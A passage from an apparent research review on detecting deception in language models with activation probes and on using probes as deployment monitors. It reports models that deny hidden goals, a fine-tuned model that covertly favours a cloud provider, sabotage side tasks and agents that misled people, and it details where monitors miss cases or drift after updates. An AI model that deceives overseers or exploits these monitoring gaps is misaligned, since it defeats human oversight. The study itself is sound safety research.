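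Many researchers therefore try to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model takes to be false. This way, they don't have to establish that the model aims to deceive. Smith and colleagues reply that researchers must still establish that the model has a belief, and that it is unclear whether fiction should count as false.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

Later studies most often use the probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, for comparison. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, explains how it works. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. In both cases, the researchers then feed in the same unfinished statement as the model's reply, such as "The blue whale is the". The two sets of activations differ only because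 of the instruction, and the researchers train a linear classifier to separate them.

The usual measure for such probes is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive reply higher than a random honest one. Chance is 0.5. The original probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included deliberate underperformance and a scenario where a trading bot can hide its insider trading from its manager. On a role-playing test, it flagged 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless ones.

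Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled over all the harmless replies, although the probe judges each reply by its average token score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2%. At the original threshold, the same probe had therefore flagged more than the stated 1% of harmless replies.

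Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374 on MASK questions about known facts. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one case, the probe flagged the model's reply as deceptive when the model played a Boeing spokesperson and told the truth about a software fault.

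The probe's average over the ten sets was 0.689. Natarajan and colleagues also trained 16 probes for specific types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Picking the best of these for each set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. But probes trained on part of a set and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The lies in most of the sets are therefore easy to detect with matching training data, though such probes may rely on cues peculiar to one set.

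They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, while the subject of the training statements explained 2.5%. They conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than particular content. The evidence supports the claim about content but is weaker on intent, because the training data contrast two instructions, and a probe could pick up any effect of being told to pretend. The standard probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

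### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Instructed lies are the easy case. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained only on English lies had an average AUROC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

Good results on instructed lies can hide failures on spontaneous ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector on Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers split the deceptive replies, they found that the detector was almost perfect on those that followed an instruction and barely worked on the rest. If both kinds are compared with the same truthful replies, the pooled AUROC is an average weighted by how common each kind is. A detector that scores 1 on instructed lies and 0.5 on spontaneous ones would get 0.98 overall if 4% of the lies were spontaneous:

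0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous cases, the model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed.

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
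|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The 0.89 is the best result from several choices of token position. Results were worse on a finer test, in which a probe trained on instructed lies to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where unrelated directions would average about 0.01. So in this model, instructed and spontaneous deception seem to share a component without having the same representation.

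### Lies and honest answers with the same wording

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 replies from four open models, in seven data sets. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on instructed lies did little better than chance on most of these sets at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions.

In the hardest set, the model is asked about hazardous knowledge and sometimes denies knowing an answer that it has been shown to know. The benchmark's probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.12 on this set. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe at layer 40, the AUROC rose to 0.936, but at the 1% threshold the probe still caught none of the 139 lies. The AUROC of 0.936 is also only slightly higher than the 0.916 achieved by checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations.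 That check scores well because nearly all the lies are denials of knowledge and few of the honest replies are.

To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They also tested 1,000 random directions to see how well one could do by chance, and the middle 95% had AUROCs of up to 0.733.

They computed one direction from role-play by averaging the model's activations over 12 deceptive roles and subtracting the average over 13 honest ones. Across five of the benchmark's data sets, this direction had a mean AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.778 for the instruction-based probe at the same layer. But on the identical denials it scored 0.721, which a random direction could match by luck, so on denials it mostly tracked the wording.

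Another direction was meant to capture knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues had an AI assistant write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They followed every question with the same scripted denials and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical denials. It also scored above the random range on Mistral Small (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly on Qwen 2.5 (0.602 against 0.584), but not on Gemma 3, where only 34 lies were available. This is some evidence that two of the models, and perhaps a third, still encode whether they know an answer when they deny knowing it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, which may differ in other ways.

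### Models trained to hide a belief

Researchers can also get reliable labels by training a belief into a model and then training the model to deny it. Smith and colleagues object that researchers still have to check whether the model holds the belief, as they would for any other model.

Cooney and colleagues tried to do so with 13 fine-tuned models. Some, for example, learned that the user is a woman and learned to deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. They also tested the belief indirectly, for instance by asking for a French translation whose grammar reveals the speaker's gender. On these indirect tests, the models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the trained gender 78% of the time.

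The standard probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. A newer probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The standard probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was a threshold that no longer suited the model. A separate AI model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed. Cooney and colleagues recognise that this is circular, because researchers can't prove that a model is lying unless they already have some way of detecting the lie. The test therefore leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect.

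Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results by training on much more varied data. Their data set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most of them, the model either contradicts or respects a well-known fact or something established earlier in the conversation, so the label doesn't depend on which model is being studied. Some of their probes are small neural networks that combine many layers and tokens, and others average linear probes over several layers.

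They tested these probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task, such as sabotage, during ordinary work. After each step, they asked a question like "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best AUROC was 0.987 in one test environment and 0.980 in another, slightly above the best AI monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning (0.977 and 0.976). On most of the larger models, the averaged linear probes came within 0.05 of the more complex ones. Natarajan and colleagues' poor results with a single probe may therefore be partly due to narrow training data. But these agents were also following instructions, so the test doesn't cover a model that deceives people for reasons of its own.

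A less artificial test used 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely, taken from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). All the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Hollinsworth and colleagues left out every answer that their AI judge rated between clearly deceptive and clearly truthful, so these scores don't measure how well the probes handle borderline cases.

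They also tested seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. Their most flexible probe separated true from false denials of a hidden goal with a median AUROC of 0.908. It scored 0.90 or more on five of the eight models and 0.63 on the worst. Comparing how likely each model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked about its honesty gave a median of 0.913. So the information is available, but in these models a probe added little to what asking the model already revealed.

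Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. When asked whether it has this goal, it gives both groups the same denial. The probe flags 94% of the denials to business customers as deceptive, but only 2% of those to free users. This could be a failure of the probe, but Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest instead that the persona the model adopts with free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, whether the model is lying depends on the context as well as on its training, which is Smith and colleagues' point about Gemini and Qwen.

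Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents whose actions can contradict their words. Real cases have since appeared. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite incidents from 2026 in which autonomous agents hacked companies and tried to mislead people. Researchers would still have to rule out simpler explanations for each incident.

### Falsehood, belief and aim

A small causal model helps to separate what these probes might be tracking. For some claim, let *B* be 1 if the model takes the claim to be true, *A* be 1 if it aims to mislead, and *S* be 1 if it asserts the claim. An honest model says what it believes and a lying one says the opposite:

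S = B if A = 0, and S = 1 − B if A = 1

A knowing falsehood is a mismatch between statement and belief:

F = [S ≠ B]

In this simple model, F always equals A, so a probe for knowing falsehood and a probe for the aim to mislead would have the same labels on plain lies and plain honest answers. Only unusual cases separate them. In role-play, F can be 1 while A is 0, and with a misleading truth, as in the earlier test set about a faulty heater, F is 0 while A is 1. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude misleading truths from their target.

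| Variable | How researchers looked for it | Evidence from reading activations | Evidence from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Answerable against unanswerable questions, with the same denial | Better than random directions on two models, narrowly on a third | Two small runs, suggestive only |
| Aim to mislead | Deceptive against honest instructions or roles | Strong on instructed lies, uneven on others | Changes deception in two Llama models |
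| Knowing falsehood | Contradictions of known or previously stated facts | Strong on instructed sabotage, mixed on hidden goals | None in the main experiments |

The best causal evidence comes from Luikham. An AI judge rated replies for deception from 0 to 100. In the scenarios without an instruction, adding the direction for instructed fabrication raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85. Subtracting the direction for instructed omission lowered the omission score from 50 to 17. In the few scenarios where the model fabricated without steering, subtracting the fabrication direction made 97% of the replies honest, compared with 35% for random directions.

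The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, but a probe at that position detected spontaneous deception barely better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.53. Probes worked best on the reply itself, so the best position for detecting deception was different from the best position for finding a direction to change it.

Al Zami and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama 3.3 70B, using 27 scenarios in which the model had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. Steering towards the deceptive roles cut the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering along the instruction-based probe's direction changed the score by only 0.09, and the 95% interval included zero. The role-play result may reflect a change in style, since the steered replies also took on the deceptive characters' way of talking and a single AI grader scored them all.

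None of these studies used interchange interventions. To test a belief direction with one, a researcher could take a base prompt on which the model denies a claim it takes to be true (B = 1, A = 1, S = 0) and a source prompt on which it honestly denies a claim it takes to be false (B = 0, A = 0, S = 0). If the researcher copies only the belief from the source into the base, the causal model predicts S = 1, so the model should now assert the claim. Neither prompt produces an assertion by itself, so a direction that carried only the wording of a denial would fail the test.

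### How Anthropic words its findings

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the company tested the model, describes an experiment with 450 questions about the model's own circumstances, such as how it feels about a conversation ending. Anthropic looked at sparse autoencoder features on replies with high readings for negative emotions and found some related to "performative behavior" and to concealing emotional states. Anthropic adds that these features "do not obviously indicate anything beyond a literal reflection of the text context".

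The evidence supports this caution. In the card's example, features related to fake smiles and hidden struggle are active where the model writes about not wanting to perform emotions it doesn't feel. A feature for the topic of faking would also be active there. To support a claim that the model was concealing something, Anthropic would need cases of concealment that the text never mentions, and an intervention that changed the concealment.

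The same card uses stronger language for its emotion probes, saying they track representations that "causally influence model behavior". Anthropic bases this on steering, which shifts preferences and behaviour as one would expect from the emotion. The card also warns that the probes respond to the emotions of any character in the text, including the user. The claim of causal influence therefore doesn't imply that a probe reading reveals what the model itself is hiding.

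According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the card, Anthropic also searched training transcripts for features related to concepts such as deception. It flagged transcripts in which a feature reached the 99th percentile, then grouped and filtered them. If the percentile comes from the same transcripts, about 1% of readings will exceed it even if the model never deceives anyone. A flag is therefore a reason to read the transcript, not a finding of deception. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic makes an even more modest claim, calling such features "practical tools" for investigating behaviour, which describes their usefulness rather than what they represent.

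### An assessment of the claim about deception

The table assesses the claim that chat models represent deception along a linear direction.

| Item | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Concept | Usually a statement the model takes to be false, with role-play often included and misleading truths often left out |
| Map | A linear probe or a difference between averages, fitted separately to each model |
| Measure | AUROC, or the share of lies caught at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies, with a few steering experiments and no interchange intervention accuracy |
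| Baseline | Chance in most studies, and random directions, identical wording or the model's own answer in a few |
| Range of inputs | Instructed lies, role-play, incentives to lie, fine-tuned models and instructed sabotage, all on open-weight models |
| Known failures | Lies under pressure in MASK, identically worded denials, some spontaneous lies, and hidden beliefs in fine-tuned models |

The evidence supports the claim that a linear probe can tell instructed lies from honest replies in several large models, and that changing certain directions in Llama 3.1 70B makes deception more or less common. In the probes that Natarajan and colleagues tested on Gemma 2, no single fixed direction tracks every kind of lie, though probes trained on more varied data cover far more kinds. It is still unknown whether any of these models represents the aim to mislead, as distinct from an instruction or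 a role, because the tests rarely include cases where a model says something false without aiming to mislead, or aims to mislead without saying something false.

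## Using a partly fitting representation to monitor a model

A developer who only wants to catch deceptive replies needs a monitor, a system that checks a model in use and flags cases for review. She doesn't have to settle whether the model represents the aim to mislead. A probe can serve as a monitor if its score rises when the model deceives. Whether a partial fit is good enough depends on how rare deception is, which kinds the probe misses, and what happens after a case is flagged.

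### Detecting a behaviour and causing it

Monitoring a behaviour requires a state that is present when the behaviour is and absent otherwise. The state does not have to affect anything, whereas a state used for steering must affect the behaviour.

A toy example shows how the best direction for steering a model can differ from the best direction for probing it. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is *y* + *n*, where *y* is 1 for deceptive replies and 0 for honest ones, and *n* is noise that depends on the topic. The second is just *n*, and later layers ignore it. The noise averages out, so the difference between the average deceptive and the average honest activation is (1, 0). This is the best direction for steering, but it is a mediocre probe, with an AUROC of 0.76 if the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting the second activation from the first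 gives exactly *y*, so the direction (1, −1) is a perfect probe. However, part of any push along (1, −1) goes into the second activation, where it has no effect, so this direction steers only 71% as well as (1, 0) for a push of the same length.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for this pattern in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a family of directions:

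w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations for the two labels, and Σ describes how activations vary among cases with the same label. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, while a very large λ gives Δμ. Across truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while Δμ scored 0.60 to 0.89. The directions were also compared for steering, at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probe steered only 21% to 64% as well as Δμ for truthfulness but about as well for sentiment, so the size of the steering gap depends on the concept.

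*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) similarly reports that sparse autoencoder features which closely track a concept in the input are relatively ineffective for steering, and that a different set of features works much better.

Luikham's best directions for steering deception came from a token position where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that activations represent non-linearly, so steering with a difference of averages fails, though a suitable probe could still detect them. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction will make a good monitor, and failed steering is no reason to reject a monitor.

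### Rare behaviours and false alarms

Suppose a chat service handles a million conversations, and the model deceives the user in 1,000 of them. The monitor flags 95% of the deceptive conversations (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). That makes 950 deceptive conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so under 9% of the conversations it flags are deceptive.

The share of flags that are right is called precision. If *r* is the recall, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of conversations that are deceptive, then:

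precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

On a test set in which half the conversations are deceptive, the same monitor would have a precision of 99%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that benchmarks contain a far higher share of bad cases than real traffic does, so scores that depend on precision are a poor guide to how a monitor performs in use. It adds that developers usually choose a threshold based on how many cases they can review. If reviewers can read 2,000 of the million conversations, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.1%, and a threshold that strict will usually also lower recall.

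*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen. It assumed that 8% of cases are bad, and required a monitor to miss at most a quarter of them and at least 70% of its flags to be correct. None of the models met both requirements. This standard is still lenient for rarer behaviour. A monitor with a false positive rate of 2.8% could just meet it, but if only one case in a thousand were bad, under 3% of that monitor's flags would be correct.

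A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no harmful cases at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 92% score below every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that flags 5% of harmless cases catches nothing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar result for a monitor meant to predict whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions in a tool's output. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 tasks on which the agent followed such instructions at least once. Gao treats the result as inconclusive because the plan required at least 40 such tasks.

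Long tasks also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If it checks a harmless task ten times, and each check independently has a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer therefore has to say whether a false positive rate applies to single messages or to whole conversations.

She also needs enough harmless examples to set the threshold. The strictest simple choice is the highest score among *m* harmless examples. To be 95% confident that this keeps the false positive rate at or below α, she needs

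m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

which is 59 independent examples for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These examples must also resemble real use. In Gao's experiment, thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on the test tasks.

### Cases that the representation doesn't cover

The 95% recall may apply only to some kinds of deception. Suppose the representation covers 80% of the deceptive conversations, perhaps those with plainly false statements, and the rest involve statements that are true but misleading. The monitor would then catch 95% of the first kind and 5% of the second.

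| Kind of deception | Conversations | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Not covered | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| Total | 1,000 | 770 | 230 |

Overall recall is 77%, the same as for a monitor that misses 23% of every kind of deception. But here 190 of the 230 misses are of one kind, so the monitor is nearly useless against that kind. If it grew from 20% to 60% of all deception, overall recall would fall to 41% without any change to the monitor. On a test set that contained only plain false statements, recall would be 95%.

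Medical researchers ran into the same problem earlier. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) explains that a label like "lung cancer" includes solid and subsolid tumours, which look different on a scan. It found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups. These differences are easy to miss when nobody has labelled the subgroups.

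Adding a second monitor helps much less if it has the same gap as the first. Suppose the second monitor also has a recall of 95% on the covered kind and 5% on the other, and that the two monitors' errors are independent within each kind. It would catch fewer than 50 of the 230 conversations the first one missed. A monitor with a recall of 5% on the covered kind and 95% on the other would catch more than 180 of them, even though its overall recall is only 23%. Either one could add nearly 10,000 false flags.

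Multiplying overall miss rates is therefore a mistake. Two monitors that each miss 23% of cases would together miss about 53 in 1,000 if their errors were independent, but the two with the same gap would miss over 180. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured a similar effect with two automated triage agents on 82,332 cases. Each agent was wrong on about 19% to 20% of cases, and both were wrong on 13.4%, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The most dangerous errors were those where the system underrated a case. The agents agreed on 91% of these, so sending a person only the cases where they disagreed would have missed that 91%.

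The best evidence for combining monitors comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic. They combined a linear probe with a text classifier, a separate language model trained to judge the conversation. This worked better than either monitor alone or two text classifiers together. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. But *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that average correlation barely predicts how much combining monitors helps, and that monitors become more alike as they improve. A developer should measure how many extra cases of each kind a second monitor catches, instead of relying on a low correlation.

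### Monitors tested at scale

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six data sets of other kinds, where the average AUROC was above 0.91. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither could be used alone where false alarms affect users. But the probe needed roughly a millionth of the computation, and its recall was much higher at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, which makes it useful as a first filter.

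McKenzie and colleagues also found some simple failures. For example, the probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". As few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved its results. They excluded conversations that their AI labeller found ambiguous, so the scores probably overstate how well the probes would do on all traffic.

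Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of conditions in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows results for some of these probes and for a language model that received the same prompts as text.

| Monitor | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmful multi-turn conversations missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
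|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99% | 63% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 2% | 5% | 14% | 75% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 88% | 36% | 0% | 3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1% | 29% | 1% | 5% |
| Selected probe, trained on short prompts | 3% | 26% | 1% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 14% | 0.7% | 20% |

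The long prompts contained up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code. A short harmful request hardly changes an average over that many tokens, so the first probe missed nearly all such requests. Taking the highest moving average fixed this but produced far more false alarms. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected weights some tokens more than others and takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. It handled long prompts well without being trained on them; including them would have made training 22 times as expensive. It still missed about a quarter of the harmful multi-turn conversations.

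To set thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. Sending only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than sending it everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on these findings in Gemini.

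Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, looking for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to a text classifier, and the combined score flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of their earlier classifier, which checked every exchange itself. False alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic, but the flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

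In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent system from the company Reflection AI, a small probe trained on more than a million labelled passages from sessions with AI agents. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. In new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that judged the text. But language models did better at low false positive rates on single requests outside a session.

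With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the probe caught 92% of harmful sessions in the researchers' own synthetic data, but only 73% of those in deployment data. With 64 users at once, the probe reduced the model's output speed by only 4.8% when it shared a processor with the model, and by 0.6% when it had its own.

High recall can still bring many false alarms when the target is harder to detect. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) used probes to detect mistakes in the commands that models send to other software. At 90% recall, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct commands in models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% in models with about 8 billion.

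### Which decisions a partial fit can support

A monitor with an average fit can be very useful for some decisions, while others depend on its worst case.

| Decision | What the monitor needs | Is a partial fit enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which conversations to review first | Higher scores for bad cases on average | Yes |
| Sending cases to a slower monitor | High recall, with a tolerable number of false alarms | Yes, for the kinds it covers |
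| Blocking replies automatically | A very low false positive rate | Only if the developer accepts lower recall |
| Estimating how common a behaviour is | Known error rates on current traffic | Only together with a random sample |
| Certifying that a behaviour is absent | High recall on every kind of case | No |

Even a precision below 9% makes triage much more efficient than random sampling. Reviewers who read the 10,940 flagged conversations in the first example would find 950 deceptive ones, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 11. A slower second monitor can then remove most of the false alarms. If it flags 95% of the deceptive conversations it receives and 2% of the harmless ones, about 82% of the conversations it flags will be deceptive. But the 50 deceptive conversations that the first monitor missed never reach the second.

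Estimating how common deception is takes more care. If *q* is the share of all conversations that the monitor flags, the share that are deceptive is:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example with the coverage gap, *q* is 1.076%. A developer who believes recall is 95% would estimate that 0.08% of conversations are deceptive, when the true figure is 0.1%. If she also believed the false positive rate was 1.1% instead of 1%, her estimate would be negative.

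Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, since these include the kinds the monitor doesn't cover. This is slow when the behaviour is rare. The 230 missed conversations are spread among about 989,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain two or three on average, and about one sample in ten would contain none.

Certifying absence is harder still. Suppose a developer monitors 10,000 conversations with a new model, and reviewers find that every flag is a false alarm. When something happens zero times in *n* independent tries, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Dividing by recall gives a limit for each kind of deception:

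- For the covered kind, with a recall of 95%, the rate is below about 1 in 3,200.
- For the other kind, with a recall of 5%, it could be as high as 1 in 167.
- For a kind that the monitor never detects, the result gives no limit at all.

A developer can't know the recall for kinds of deception that nobody has thought to test, and deliberate evasion could lower recall even for the tested kinds. So she can say that reviewers found no deception of the tested kinds above a certain rate, but not that the model doesn't deceive.

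Alfano and colleagues apply similar caution to false alarms. One of the language models they tested flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but they note that its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.12%, or 1,200 false alarms per million sessions.

### When to test again

A probe depends on the activations of one particular model, so further training can break it even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models and kept the probes fixed while updating the models. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in only 1% to 3%. Across all updates, probes for private information suffered large drops 57% of the time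 and probes for refusal 8%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast between fine-tuning and quantization. On Qwen2.5-3B, standard probes lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after fine-tuning on refusals, while quantization alone caused no comparable drop.

A monitor can stop working as intended even if its AUROC is stable. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same, but more of the harmless conversations cross the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate and then tested them on updated versions of public models. The rate at least doubled or at least halved in 11 of 18 tests. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean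 about 151,000 false alarms in the million conversations instead of 10,000. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests.

This problem takes little work to fix. The developer runs a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and resets the threshold, with no new labels needed. This restored the intended rate in all nine tests in the first phase of Shire and Kim's study.

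For probes that had lost accuracy, Duan also tried translating the new model's activations into the old model's format. This repair worked in all 111 cases that needed it, judged by AUROC. But Shire and Kim found that a similar repair often left the false positive rate too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5, so the threshold also needs resetting.

Duan recommends checking probes by default after any fine-tuning. Checking recall requires labelled cases of each kind of behaviour the monitor is supposed to catch, because harmless prompts can't show whether recall has changed. The results for Gemini suggest also checking probes when the use changes but the model doesn't, for instance when a service starts to accept much longer documents.

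## Choosing between a degree, a threshold and a yes or no

A developer who uses a probe as a monitor can publish its recall and false positive rate without saying that the model represents anything. A researcher making a claim about the model itself has to decide how to describe a partial fit. She can state a degree, answer yes or no according to a threshold, or insist that only an exact fit counts.

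### The case for degrees

The simplest argument for degrees is that exact fit is rare, so a rule that requires it would let researchers claim almost nothing. Futrell and Mahowald point out that no one will find a circuit that implements a linguistic function exactly, either in a brain or in a large network. They suggest that linguists may have to get used to "shades of gray". They also reject the conclusion that language models lack linguistic structure just because they parse some sentences wrongly.

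This doesn't yet show that representation itself comes in degrees. No steel ball is exactly spherical, but an engineer can keep the exact definition of a sphere and say that a ball meets it to within a micrometre.

Networks in the middle of training provide a better reason to state claims as a matter of degree. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and co-authors on a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where 55 + 71 makes 13. The network first memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. At various points in training, the researchers tested each part of the network alone, first switching off the part that computes sums by a general method, then switching off everything else instead. The general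 method was in place before accuracy jumped. The jump came as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. A yes-or-no test based on accuracy would therefore date the general method too late. Two scores, one for each part, describe the half-trained network much better.

Another argument is that a pattern can be real despite its exceptions. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, considers six pictures of 900 dots each. One program printed them all, and it was set to produce five black bars, with a different share of random errors in most of the pictures. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot. The full list takes 900 bits. The alternative is to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. If each dot has a chance *p* of being wrong, the exceptions take on average about

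900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

Specifying which dots are wrong takes 73 bits when 1% are wrong, 730 when 25% are, and 900 when half are. Describing the bars takes only a few dozen more, so at 25% errors there is still a small saving and the pattern is still real. At 50% there is no saving, so the pattern is gone.

The number of bits a pattern saves is a matter of degree, but Dennett's test for whether the pattern is real has a yes-or-no answer, because any saving is enough. On this test, a picture with 25% errors contains a real pattern and a lot of noise, rather than a pattern that is 75% real. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) disputes the test, arguing that the way data scientists work undermines Dennett's appeal to compression.

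Philosophers of belief come closer to saying that representation itself is graded. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four requirements for an internal state to count as a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it treats "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as opposites, and gives the same answer when someone rephrases a sentence.
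- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use:** it affects what the model writes.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that a state can meet each of their requirements for belief to a degree, and that the better it meets them, the more helpful it is to treat it as a belief. They note that people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. But they give no way to weigh one requirement against another, so a state that is very accurate but barely coherent has no obvious overall score.

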